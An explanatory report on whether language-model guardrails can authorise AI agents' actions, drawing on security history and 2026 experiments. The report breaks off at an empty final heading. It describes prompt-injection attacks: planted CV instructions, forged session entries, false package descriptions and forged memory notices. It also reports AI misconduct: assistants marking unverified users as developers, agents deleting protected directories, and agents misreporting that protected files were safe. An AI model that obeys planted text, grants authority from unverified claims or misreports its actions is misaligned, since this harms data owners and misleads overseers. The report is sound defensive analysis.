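# Using a language model's reasoning to make security decisions in deployed systems

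## How an agent's actions are authorised, and where a model's reasoning comes in

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can cause actions in other systems, such as reading files, issuing refunds, changing account settings and running commands on servers. In older software, code with fixed conditions decides which actions are allowed. In many agent deployments, a language model now makes some or all of that decision. It reads the request and a policy (a statement of which actions an organisation permits, for whom and under what conditions), then reasons in words towards a yes or a no. How far to rely on that reasoning is a question about computer security as much as about AI, and much of the vocabulary for it is decades old.

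### From text to action

A language model by itself can only output text. To let it act, a developer describes each available tool to the model in a schema, a fixed format that lists the arguments the tool takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains the steps that follow. The application sends the model the user's message and the tool descriptions. Instead of answering, the model may return a tool call, a structured request for, say, the current temperature in Paris. The application's own code runs the function, gets 25 degrees, and sends that result back to the model with the original prompt and the earlier call. The model then writes its reply to the user.

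An agent repeats this loop many times. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the result to a file. That one request leads to an email search, a retrieval and a write to local storage.

The model never accesses the mailbox or the disk directly. Code can always stop an action between the tool call and its execution, though developers don't have to add such a check. Some checks cover only the form of the call. OpenAI, for example, offers a strict setting that ensures a call's arguments always match the schema, so a call to delete a customer's account will have an account number in the right field, but the schema doesn't specify who may delete that account.

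### Who is asking, and may they do this

Security engineers distinguish authentication from authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request. The glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access to a system. Authorisation decides whether that party's requested action may be carried out. One of several definitions in the same glossary is verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. Authorisation therefore takes an identity as its input, and a check that starts from the wrong identity will give the wrong answer even if it applies the policy perfectly.

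Conventional software gets the user's identity from a login session or a cryptographic token. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote*, an opinion piece from June 2026, observes that a sentence doesn't carry the caller's identity, as a direct request from one program to another at least does. When a user types "I am the administrator", the text doesn't prove who the user is. Claiming to be someone else to gain that person's authority is called identity spoofing. The application's code can supply the identity by taking the account from the login session, which nobody can alter by chatting, and passing it to the function alongside the model's arguments. Without that code, the agent acts with its own permissions for whoever is talking to it.

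*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, gave this failure its name. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

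No component had malfunctioned. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its privileges by someone who lacks them. Hardy considered making the compiler refuse certain file names but rejected the idea because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. He preferred capabilities, where the user hands over an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such reference to hand over. An agent that acts for hundreds of employees through one powerful service account is in the same position as Hardy's compiler.

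A language model is in a worse position than the compiler in one respect, because the compiler could tell an instruction from a piece of data and the model cannot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why, using the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model may comply. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model reads in order to redirect what it does. Database engineers dealt with a similar attack by building queries in which the engine treats user input as data whatever it contains. A model has no equivalent, because the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach it as a single run of text from which it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one).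 Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions helps, but David C considers models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

Authorisation is also difficult because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a ticket in a software project, finds that the ticket depends on another one, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it extends the task. Current agents cannot reliably track where an instruction came from.

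The classic way to control programs that nobody can fully trust comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study proposed a reference monitor, a check outside the program that compares every access to data, devices or other programs with a list of what the user may do. The check must be tamper-proof, it must run every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson faulted one commercial operating system of the time for its size, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in NIST's current catalogue of security controls, repeats the three requirements almost word for word. A few dozen lines of code between the tool call and its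 execution can meet all three, but a language model with billions of learned parameters is too large to analyse and test completely with any method now available. Anderson also stated that the scheme depends on authentication, because a reference monitor that misidentifies the user will apply someone else's rights.

### Three kinds of guardrail

Developers use the word guardrail for almost any check around a model. For deciding on actions there are three main kinds.

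A rule-based guardrail is ordinary code. The programmer chooses its input, usually the fields of the tool call and facts from the company's own systems. It returns allow or block, sometimes with a warning or a referral to a human. It takes very little compute to run, always gives the same answer to the same input, and an auditor can read it.

A harmless action and a harmful one can look alike. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), the work of one independent researcher, gives the example of a command that fetches a secret, such as a password, from a server cluster. An engineer might run the same command to fix a fault as a thief would run to steal the secret. Yang wrote an extra pack of rules for cloud systems and tested it on actions that had not been used to write it. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change in the categories where the right decision depends on intent or destination.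 For database actions, it stayed at 29%. Yang concludes that rules cannot separate such cases "by construction", which seems too strong. The argument holds for rules that match the text of a command, but a rule that checks something outside the command, such as a record of who is on call, might tell the engineer from the thief.

A classifier guardrail is a model, trained on labelled examples, that takes in text and returns a label or score without giving reasons. Llama Guard, for example, sorts messages by a list of safety categories. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, point out that training fixes such a list in the model's weights, so a company cannot simply edit it when its policy changes. Classifiers are fairly fast, and Llama Guard 3 took 0.83 seconds per check in their measurements. A classifier run with the same settings will ordinarily give the same text the same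 score, but it may score a rewording differently, and nobody can tell in advance which rewordings will change the score.

A reasoning guardrail is a language model that receives the proposed action, some of the surrounding context and a policy, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The policy is supplied as text at the time of use (a runtime policy), so an administrator can change it by editing a paragraph. Writing out the reasoning makes each check slower. Kazemi Rad and colleagues timed a 20-billion-parameter reasoning guardrail from OpenAI at about 8 seconds per check on its lowest reasoning setting and 63 seconds on its highest, while an accuracy score that penalises both misses and false alarms fell from 90.5 to 82.0. The researchers, at the bank Capital One, were presenting a rival model, and they tested the guardrail on users' messages, whereas an agent's guardrail would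 judge tool calls, so the figures are best taken as a rough guide to how long checks take. Christodorescu and colleagues also note that the same prompt can yield different outputs, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the verdict is not fully repeatable.

The names don't match the definitions neatly. Llama Guard is itself a language model, tuned to output a label. Another guardrail in the Capital One comparison, DynaGuard, accepts a policy at run time and can give its verdict with written reasoning (6.7 seconds) or without it (2.3 seconds). Developers also often say "classifier" when they mean a model that reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the reviewer in the company's coding agent a "transcript classifier", although it is a general-purpose Claude model with a written policy in its prompt, and it reasons in words whenever its quick first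 answer is to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also uses "classifier" and, in a later update, "automated check". Readers who see "classifier" in a product description should check whether the model writes reasons and whether it gets its policy at run time, because results for a small trained detector do not carry over to a large model that reasons before giving a verdict, or the other way round.

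### Where the reasoning sits

In the simplest arrangement, the agent itself decides whether its actions are allowed. The developer writes the policy into the agent's standing instructions and relies on the agent not to make forbidden calls. This needs no extra software, but the model trying to finish the task also has to judge what it may do, and it bases that judgement on its whole context, including any text an attacker has placed there. If it wrongly allows an action and no code checks the call, the action goes ahead.

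Alternatively, a separate reviewer can examine each proposed action before it runs. The developer has to choose what the reviewer receives. Anthropic gives its reviewer the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results that tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer by claiming that the user already agreed, and instructions planted in a web page never reach the reviewer directly. However, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested, because it did not receive their requests. Fixed rules run before the reviewer, so some actions, such as reading a file, do not involve a second model.

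The model can also reason earlier, by writing a policy for code to enforce, as several research systems do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on ticket 745 in a software project. A suitable policy lets the agent open the ticket and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If a planted instruction later redirects the agent, the code still refuses every other call. This protection depends on the policy being right, because the code will also enforce a policy that allows too much. Follow-up requests are also difficult. When the user next asks for a summary of the ticket, the system can wipe the agent's memory and start again, which is safe but loses useful context, or it can keep the context and write the new policy with untrusted text already in it.

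### A request for the salary file

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can find and share documents. The assistant's account can open every folder, including payroll. Company policy allows only payroll staff to have the salary file, unless the finance director approves an exception. An employee in the events team, logged in under her own name, asks the assistant to share the file with her and says the finance director approved it. The assistant drafts a tool call that specifies a file, a recipient and a level of access.

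Authentication has established who she is, but not whether the director, who has taken no part in the conversation, approved the request. Her message would be the same whether the director agreed last Tuesday or has never heard of the request. No check based only on the message can distinguish these two situations, however intelligent the checker is.

A rule-based guardrail ignores the sentence about approval. It takes the file's label, the recipient and her account from the session, and finds that she is not in payroll. If the company keeps approvals in a system where only the director's account can create one, the rule can also look for an entry that covers this file and this recipient. The entry exists in only one of the two situations, so this check distinguishes them. If the director gives approvals in the corridor, there is no entry, and the rule blocks honest and dishonest requests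 alike. The rule also depends on the label. If somebody has saved a copy of the salaries as an unlabelled planning spreadsheet, the rule will allow it to be sent.

A classifier guardrail receives her message, and possibly the contents of the file. If it receives the contents, it may well flag the unlabelled spreadsheet as personal financial data, which the rule could not do. But the classifier did not learn a category for the finance director's exception, which is specific to this company. The true and false claims of approval use the same words, so they get the same score, and any threshold will block both or allow both.

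A reasoning guardrail receives the policy, the message and the tool call. From these it can infer that the file falls under the policy, that an exception exists, and that the only evidence for the exception is the word of the person who would benefit from it. If that person had quoted the director as approving "the salary totals", the guardrail could detect that the approval didn't cover the whole file. It cannot determine by reasoning whether the director said yes, so a good verdict would be to hold the request and ask the director through the director's own account.

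The reviewer may also believe her. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had correctly recognised the action as dangerous but misjudged whether something the user said amounted to consent for it. Anthropic calls what misled the reviewer "approval-shaped evidence", and an unsupported mention of the finance director is a clear example. The developer's reviewer would probably do better with access to the approval records, but the record would then supply the decisive fact, and a short piece of code can read the same record. The model would be useful where the record needs interpreting, for example when an entry approves "pay data for the autumn budget" and names no file.

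### Counting the mistakes

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. Many sources, including Anthropic, call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. The invented counts below describe an assistant that handles 10,000 requests, 100 of which are forbidden.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets through | Total |
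|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the false-block rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Forgetting that these rates have different denominators causes much confusion. Although the false-block rate is only 1%, more than half of the 189 blocked requests were acceptable, because acceptable requests are so much more common than forbidden ones. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because this guardrail is right 98.9% of the time, while one that never blocked anything would be right 99.0% of the time and miss every forbidden request.

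Lowering the miss rate usually means blocking more legitimate requests, since a guardrail told to block when in doubt will stop more of both kinds. Which error to prefer depends on how much harm each one does. An employee who is wrongly blocked can write to the finance director, but the disclosure of a salary file to a colleague can't be undone. The miss rate also describes a single attempt, and an attacker can make several. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A reasoning guardrail may answer identical requests differently, whereas a fixed rule will give the same answer each time as long as the records it consults haven't changed.

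## Arguments for and against letting a model decide

Several arguments for and against letting a model authorise actions depend only on how models and access controls are built, so they can be assessed before any testing. Most of the arguments against come from computer security. The main argument in favour is that whether an action should be allowed often depends on circumstances that no rule covers.

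### One sequence of tokens

The shared-channel argument starts from the fact that a model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. The sequence includes instructions, documents such as the CV in the recruitment example, notes from earlier sessions and tool results, with markers showing which parts come from the system, the user or a tool. If a web page contains a sentence attributed to an administrator, the sentence reaches the model as more tokens in the same sequence. Anyone able to put text on the page could have written it, so the attribution deserves no more trust than the rest of the page.

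The markers could protect against this, because the application writes them and outsiders ordinarily cannot. A model that always followed them would treat a sentence in a tool result as tool output, whatever the sentence claimed. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models do this. They wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Because the text never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then gave the models text phrased like a user's message but marked as tool output. In three of the models, the probe's average probability that this was user text was between 79% and 88%.

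The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models identify a speaker more by style than by markers.

Better training might correct that, but markers identify only the channel a claim came through, even when a model reads them perfectly. In the salary-file example, a correct marker would show that the message came from the employee but wouldn't confirm the director's approval. Experiments are needed to measure how often models act on false claims of authority.

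### Identity held by the host

The shared-channel argument covers only what the model receives as text. The host (the application that runs the model) has other information. It can take the user's account from the login session, record which tool returned a result, and check a digital signature. It matters whether the host then acts on these facts in code or describes them to the model.

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) compared the two options using agents that choose software packages from a catalogue. In the paper's attack, a publisher's description of its own package includes a false statement about a rival package, for instance that it is no longer maintained. The publisher's account is genuine and the description contains no instructions, so a defence that checks for forged sources or planted commands doesn't detect the attack. The catalogue records who published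 each entry, but the agent treats the description as fact.

A simple defence is to tell the model who wrote each description. The researchers rewrote every description as a quotation attributed to its publisher, and the agent still chose the attacker's package in all 72 test cases. It repeated the attribution in its answers, then reasoned as though the claim were true. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the number to 51. These figures come from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which made the wrong choice every time without a defence. Across 13 other models, the undefended attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 88%, so the labels might work better on a more resistant model.

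The researchers propose checking whether a publisher has what they call standing to make a claim. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not a competitor's, unless the platform has designated it to make that kind of claim, as a platform might designate a security team to issue warnings. Code can check standing by comparing the publisher's account with the subject of the claim, without determining whether the claim is true. Removing sentences that failed the check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked and changed none of 348 honest selections.

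A language model still has to read the description to identify what each claim is about, and this step is less dependable. On 600 pairs of honest entries, two models flagged 1.0% and 0.7%, but both flagged only two of the eight pairs that either one flagged. The check also allows false claims that publishers make about their own products.

The same idea applies to the salary file. The employee is entitled to explain why she needs it but not to announce the finance director's decision, so a guardrail could disregard what she says about the decision without judging whether she is honest.

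Relying on the host to identify who is speaking also requires the host to protect its records. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) examined Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three agents that write and run software on a developer's machine. When resuming a saved session, all three loaded a forged entry in the session record as a message from the user. The host wrote the marker identifying the speaker, but it took the speaker's identity from a file it didn't authenticate.

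### A model as a reference monitor

Anderson's reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be simple enough for people to verify. According to Li and colleagues, rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of these requirements. The prompt doesn't intercept anything, an attacker's text may appear in the same context as the rules, and nobody can establish in advance how the model will weigh the rules against that text.

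A separate model that reviews tool calls can meet the requirement to check everything if the surrounding code refuses to run any call the reviewer has not approved. In the three coding agents, Li and colleagues found access checks inside individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A rule engine attached only to the file tool would have the same gap.

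Tampering is harder to rule out. An operator can keep the reviewer's policy and weights where the agent cannot change them, but an attacker may still influence the verdict through what the reviewer reads. When an agent asks to read untrusted material, the monitor defined in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) decides based only on the name of the source tool, so the content cannot affect its decision. A developer can also restrict what a model reviewer reads, as Anthropic does by withholding tool results. However, the reviewer must still read the proposed action, and if that action is to send an email, the body may contain an attacker's words.

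A model falls furthest short on verification. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that denies unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce its policy. They compare this to relying on a no-execute bit, the processor setting that stops a machine from running data as code, that works only with some probability. They also note that an attacker can use optimisation to search for inputs that look harmless but produce the wrong verdict.

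By contrast, *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor called ARM that plausibly has all three properties. ARM runs as a separate process, is meant to be the only route between the model and its tools, and passes each call through four layers of deterministic checks, any of which can deny it. Developers can test each layer separately. However, ARM checks every call only if the deployment has no other route to the tools, and even if developers verify that ARM follows its policy, the policy itself may be poor.

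A model can still be useful as a check, even though it fails Anderson's requirements. Spam filters and malware scanners fail them too, and organisations rightly use both. Failing the requirements means only that a system that needs a guarantee cannot get it from the model's verdict.

### Repeated attempts

Let p be a guardrail's miss rate on a single attempt. The guardrail stops that attempt with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, it stops all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, and the probability that at least one gets through is

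1 − (1 − p)^k

With a miss rate of 2%, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). The chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt. Keeping it below 1% over 50 attempts would require a miss rate of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 2% of attack texts always work on a model and the other 98% never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 50 times still has only a 2% chance of succeeding. Real models are somewhere between this case and full independence. Louck and colleagues had put an identical decision to the same model twice in 47 cases, and its choice changed in one of them. A model used as a judge in another defence they tested changed its verdict on identical inputs 16% of the time, so resending the same text would help an attacker more against that judge.

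An average miss rate can also hide differences between deployments. If half of all systems have a miss rate of 4% and the other half have a miss rate of zero, the average is 2%. At least one of 50 independent attempts would then succeed against 43.5% of systems, fewer than if every system had a 2% miss rate. Among the vulnerable half, however, the figure is 87%, which is higher than an operator would expect from the average.

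The probability is higher than 64% if attackers learn from refusals. A refusal may reveal which part of a request caused it, making the next attempt more likely to succeed. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on standard safety tests. The host can count refusals and suspend an account after the fifth, but this does little against an attacker who can plant text in many places or open new accounts. Also, p is normally measured on a fixed set of test cases, and an attacker has no reason to choose from that set at random.

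Persistence can also defeat fixed rules. If a rule searches commands for forbidden words, an attacker can keep trying variants until one gets through, and that variant will then work every time until somebody changes the rule. Repetition is useless only when a rule covers the whole class of actions. For example, if an account has no permission to write to the payroll folder and every route to the folder enforces this, all of its requests to write there will fail, however many it makes.

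### The argument from context

The first argument for letting a model decide is that the same action can be legitimate or harmful depending on who requested it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a file with a particular number. If the user asked for a clean-up, the agent should delete the file. If an outsider planted the instruction, deleting the file destroys the user's data. A rule that simply blocks or allows deletion would either stop the clean-up or permit the attack.

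Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, make the same point about deleting emails, which may be proper or improper depending on what the emails contain, why the user wants to delete them, and whether the account is personal or belongs to an employer. Someone writing rules for a program that does one job can handle a few such combinations of circumstances. A general assistant will meet combinations that nobody foresaw, so its fixed rules will be too strict in some situations and too lax in others. Asking the user to confirm every action isn't a good alternative, because people tire of the questions and approve too much.

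An action's effects may need interpreting as well as its purpose. *Tether* (2026) observes that rule systems for agents usually assume structured calls with known effects and explicit targets. Commands typed into a terminal often have neither, so many products use a second model to review them before they run. Browser agents present a similar difficulty, since a policy about clicks and keystrokes would be meaningless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that solves this without a model judge by applying its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce. Rules can sometimes replace a model's interpretation if they are applied where the meaning of an action is visible.

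The argument is therefore stronger for some kinds of context than for others. A deletion rule can look up who owns a file and whether a backup exists, just as a rule might check the on-call record. But no field records whether an old draft counts as clutter, or whether "tidy up the project" includes last year's invoices. Those questions require interpreting the request, and a language model is the obvious candidate for doing that without asking a person each time.

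However, interpretation does not remove the conflict between safety and usefulness. According to *Kairos* (2026), whether an action is authorised often depends on where an instruction came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody specified in advance. A monitor that can only release or refuse an action when the agent proposes it will sometimes refuse legitimate work or release an attack. This is true of both reasoning guardrails and rules. *Kairos* proposes holding the action's effects in a staging area and deciding later, when more evidence is available. The system must then tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will continue as if the action had happened.

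### Four contextual properties

Siu and colleagues turn the argument from context into a formal definition. They define the context of an action as the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the set of authenticated sources and a graph recording who may access or send what. An action is secure in its context if it has four properties, which they illustrate with a cooking assistant.

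- **Task alignment** requires a permitted objective and a course of action that still serves it. An assistant asked to order ingredients violates it by adding a frying pan to the basket because the recipe recommends one.
- **Action alignment** requires each action to serve the objective. Looking up a user's medical records in order to suggest recipes violates it, even if the assistant has access to those records.
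- **Source authorisation** requires the instructions behind an action to come from authenticated sources. If a recipe page specifies which payment card to use and the assistant obeys, it violates this property.
- **Data isolation** requires information to flow only where permissions allow. An assistant violates it by mentioning one user's grocery budget to another user.

Code can check part of each property, but every property also contains something that a system must judge or infer.

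| Property | What code can look up | What needs judgement or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Whether the task is on a list of permitted tasks | What the user wants, and whether the steps so far serve it |
| Action alignment | Whether a tool is allowed for a predefined task | Whether this action serves this request |
| Source authorisation | Whether a source is authenticated | Which inputs caused the action |
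| Data isolation | Whether data may pass from a source to a destination | Where information came from after a model has reworded or combined it |

The lookups are ordinary access control. For the rest, Siu and colleagues assume oracles, functions that always return the right answer, and they acknowledge that real systems can only approximate them. Working out which inputs caused a model's action is an unsolved problem. A language model can judge whether an action serves a request, but it may not do so consistently, and its accuracy may fall when an attacker chooses the inputs. Siu and colleagues make a good case that taking context into account requires judgement, but they don't establish that any current model judges well enough.

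The formula also has a flaw. Write T for task alignment, A for action alignment, S for the condition that every instructing source is authenticated, and D for data isolation. In this shorthand, an action is secure when

T and A and (S or A) and D

The bracket is there because users often delegate to outside text. Someone who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants the oven set as the web page directs, although the page is not an authenticated source. But the formula already requires A, and the bracket is true whenever A is true, so the formula reduces to T and A and D, and source authorisation has no effect. Siu and colleagues say that the payment-card example is a violation even though it satisfies task and action alignment, but their formula would allow it unless data isolation failed. A better version might let outside text guide the ordinary steps of a delegated task but require an authenticated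 user to make any privileged choice, such as which payment card to use. Code could enforce this requirement using a fixed list of privileged choices.

Harm can also come from a combination of actions. An agent might copy a confidential file into a shared folder for one good reason and later open the folder to everyone for another. Each step serves the request, but together they expose the file. The researchers derived their four properties from attacks described in 87 papers and don't claim the list is complete.

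### Dividing the decision

If code enforces reliably and a model interprets flexibly, a system can use each for what it does well. In Conseca, a prototype built by Tsai and Bagdasarian, a model writes a policy for each task and code enforces it. When a user asked for replies to urgent work emails, the model wrote a policy that let the agent send messages only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy also forbade deleting emails.

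The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and any context the developer has decided to trust, but it never reads incoming emails. Trusting more context makes the policy more precise but also gives attackers more places to hide instructions, since even a file name can contain text. The design fails for some requests, such as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a manager's email. The model can't predict which actions to allow because it isn't permitted to read the email.

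In a test on 20 tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 without any policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed rule that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade every change, because every task required a change. The test also included a planted email asking for certain messages to be forwarded. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, while the rule against deletion didn't block it. The test used only 20 invented tasks and one planted email, so it shows that the design can work but gives little idea of how often it would fail.

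Another arrangement separates helpfulness from harmlessness by having one model propose actions and a second reject harmful ones. If the proposal is useful with probability at least a, and the judge classifies it correctly with probability at least b, the chance that either model makes a mistake is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). Both are therefore right with probability at least a + b − 1. For example, if the proposer is right 99% of the time and the judge 98%, both are right at least 97% of the time, even if their errors are related. Similarly, if there is a limit on an attacker's chance of defeating each model alone, the attacker's chance of defeating the pair is at most the sum of those limits.

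The proof depends mostly on that proviso. The judge must meet its standard on the proposals an attacker can bring about, which may look nothing like its test cases. The proof also assumes that "useful" and "harmless" have definite answers, although no program can compute them in general. It establishes that combining two dependable parts produces a dependable system, but whether a language model is a dependable judge of harm remains an open question.

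The result also doesn't guarantee that any work gets done. If a proposer's ideas were always useful but always harmful, it would meet its own standard perfectly, and a perfect judge would reject all of them. The pair is helpful only if the proposer usually finds actions that are harmless as well as useful. The proposer can also make the judge's task easier by writing its plan as structured code, so that a conventional verification tool can prove the plan obeys the policy. The judge then doesn't have to be a language model, provided someone can state the policy precisely enough for the tool to check.

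## Experiments with false claims of identity and authority

A model cannot confirm an identity claim that reaches it only as text, but it can respond correctly by treating the claim as unproven and refusing requests that depend on it. Several experiments from 2026 measured whether models do this.

Kulkarni and Tawade named the underlying problem the authorization verification gap in a June 2026 preprint, *Unverifiable Identity Claims as a Structural Vulnerability in LLMs*. As Abbas and Xu summarise it in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), models can change their behaviour because of a claim about identity or permission that they have no external way to check. Abbas and Xu's own experiment examined what happens after a model has correctly rejected such a claim.

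### A test that the model sets and grades

The experiment tested ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. The researchers told each of the first four that they had belonged to the team that developed it, and asked whether it could verify this from the conversation alone. All four answered that they could not. Llama, which went through a longer version of the procedure, also rejected the unsupported claim.

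The researchers then asked each assistant to write ten questions that would distinguish one of its developers from an ordinary user. They answered the questions and asked for a verdict of Verified, Not Verified or Cannot Verify. Claude declined to write the test, saying it could ask about internal details but had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but treated them as a test of knowledge, and returned Cannot Verify. Qwen and Mistral both returned Verified, and Qwen welcomed the user back and offered help with the codebase. Llama gave no formal verdict but accepted the user as its original developer.

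The researchers prepared their answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. They never supplied an employee record, a company login or a signed credential. Some questions were about information that the model could not have checked. Mistral, for example, asked about an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation metrics. It had no record of the right answers, so it could judge only whether a reply sounded like a developer's.

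The procedure in this experiment is circular because the model chose the questions, set the standard for a good answer and graded the replies, all using the same information available to it when it wrote that it couldn't verify the user. The replies showed only that the user could write fluent technical answers. A website's password check, by contrast, compares the password with something stored before the visitor arrived.

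A better test of knowledge wouldn't verify a user's identity. Even if the model had a reliable answer key, correct answers would show only that the user had access to the information. A former employee, a reader of leaked documents or someone consulting another language model might have it too. Harder questions reduce the number of people who could answer, but they don't show which of them is answering.

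The false verdicts did not lead to new privileges in the follow-up questions. Qwen and Mistral both said that the verified status did not change their refusals, their tool permissions or the user's access to private information. Llama went further and claimed to see hidden settings of the system it was running on, though some of its claims conflicted with the actual machine. It still refused to provide server names, passwords for other services or similar secrets. Abbas and Xu conclude that false authentication and privilege escalation are separate failures. For Qwen and Mistral, however, the evidence is the models' descriptions of their own behaviour. The researchers observed no tool use, so the experiment can't show whether an agent with real tools would have kept its permissions unchanged.

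The verdict becomes more dangerous if other software stores it. An application might write "developer, verified" into an agent's memory, and a later step may treat it as fact. *Silence Is Endorsement*, a paper from September 2026, describes a similar failure when one agent passes work to another. A summary can preserve the claim that someone authorised an action but drop the note that nobody had verified it. An application can prevent both failures by letting only its login system create or change a record of who the user is.

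Abbas and Xu report one outcome for each model and don't say how many times they repeated the procedure. Another run might have ended differently. The assistants also received different answers, because each wrote its own questions. The experiment shows that some assistants can abandon a correct refusal through their own reasoning, but the result of three out of five is not an estimate of how often this happens.

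### Forged notices in an agent's memory

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) ran a much larger set of experiments on agents that could delete files and that kept notes between sessions. One note contained an instruction to preserve a project directory. Leong then added a forged note with a claim of authority and an instruction to delete files. This represents an attacker who can write to the agent's memory but can't change its standing instructions. The deletion tool was simulated, so no files were lost. Leong counted a trial as a failure only if the model issued a tool call that an ordinary application would have executed.

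When their standing instructions did not prohibit deletion, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the deletion call in all of their 150 trials with one fixed forged notice. Without the notice, they issued it in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively.

Leong, an independent researcher, first published the work in August 2026. In an October revision, Leong withdrew the main interpretations of the first version, including its measure of how often models recognised a forgery. Leong is unusually frank about errors in the revision but has not released the data or code, and no one else has replicated the results. Leong reached the commercial models through an institution's gateway and could not confirm which version of a model had answered.

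### One set of trials, three failure rates

To test whether the result depended on the wording of one notice, Leong wrote 50 notices and tried each one ten times on each of 29 endpoints (models as a provider offers them under particular names). Removing errors left 14,294 trials. The failure rate was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which tool calls count as failures.

| What counts as a failure | Trials that count | Average across endpoints |
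|---|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected directory | 164 | 1.21% |
| A delete call that covers the protected directory, including a call on a folder that contains it | 1,823 | 12.9% |
| Any delete call | 2,851 | 20.2% |

The averages give each endpoint equal weight, so they differ slightly from the counts divided by 14,294.

The first two rows differ because none of the 50 notices named a directory, so the agent had to choose one. It usually chose the workspace folder, which contained the protected project directory. Leong's original rule checked the call for the project directory's path, so it recorded these trials as successes for the agent. On a real computer, deleting the workspace folder and its contents would have deleted the project too. The third row adds 1,028 calls that targeted other locations, such as a folder for temporary files.

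The second rule is closer to what the owner of the files would care about, although Leong chose it after seeing the data and fixed the first before collecting them. Normally that order is a reason to trust the first figure more, since a researcher who chooses a rule afterwards can pick the one that gives the more striking result. The second rule assumes that the tool deletes subfolders and that a call with no directory refers to the whole workspace. Without the latter assumption, the average is 11.2%. The second figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6.6% to 20.1%, because the endpoints differ so much.

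The agents' own reports would have been a poor guide to what happened. Two models judged the text from 1,647 trials in which the agent had tried to delete a parent folder. In 94% of them, both found that the agent reported deleting the workspace, a parent folder or all the files. In 62%, both found that it reported a deletion and also stated or implied that the protected directory was safe.

### Requests that claim no authority

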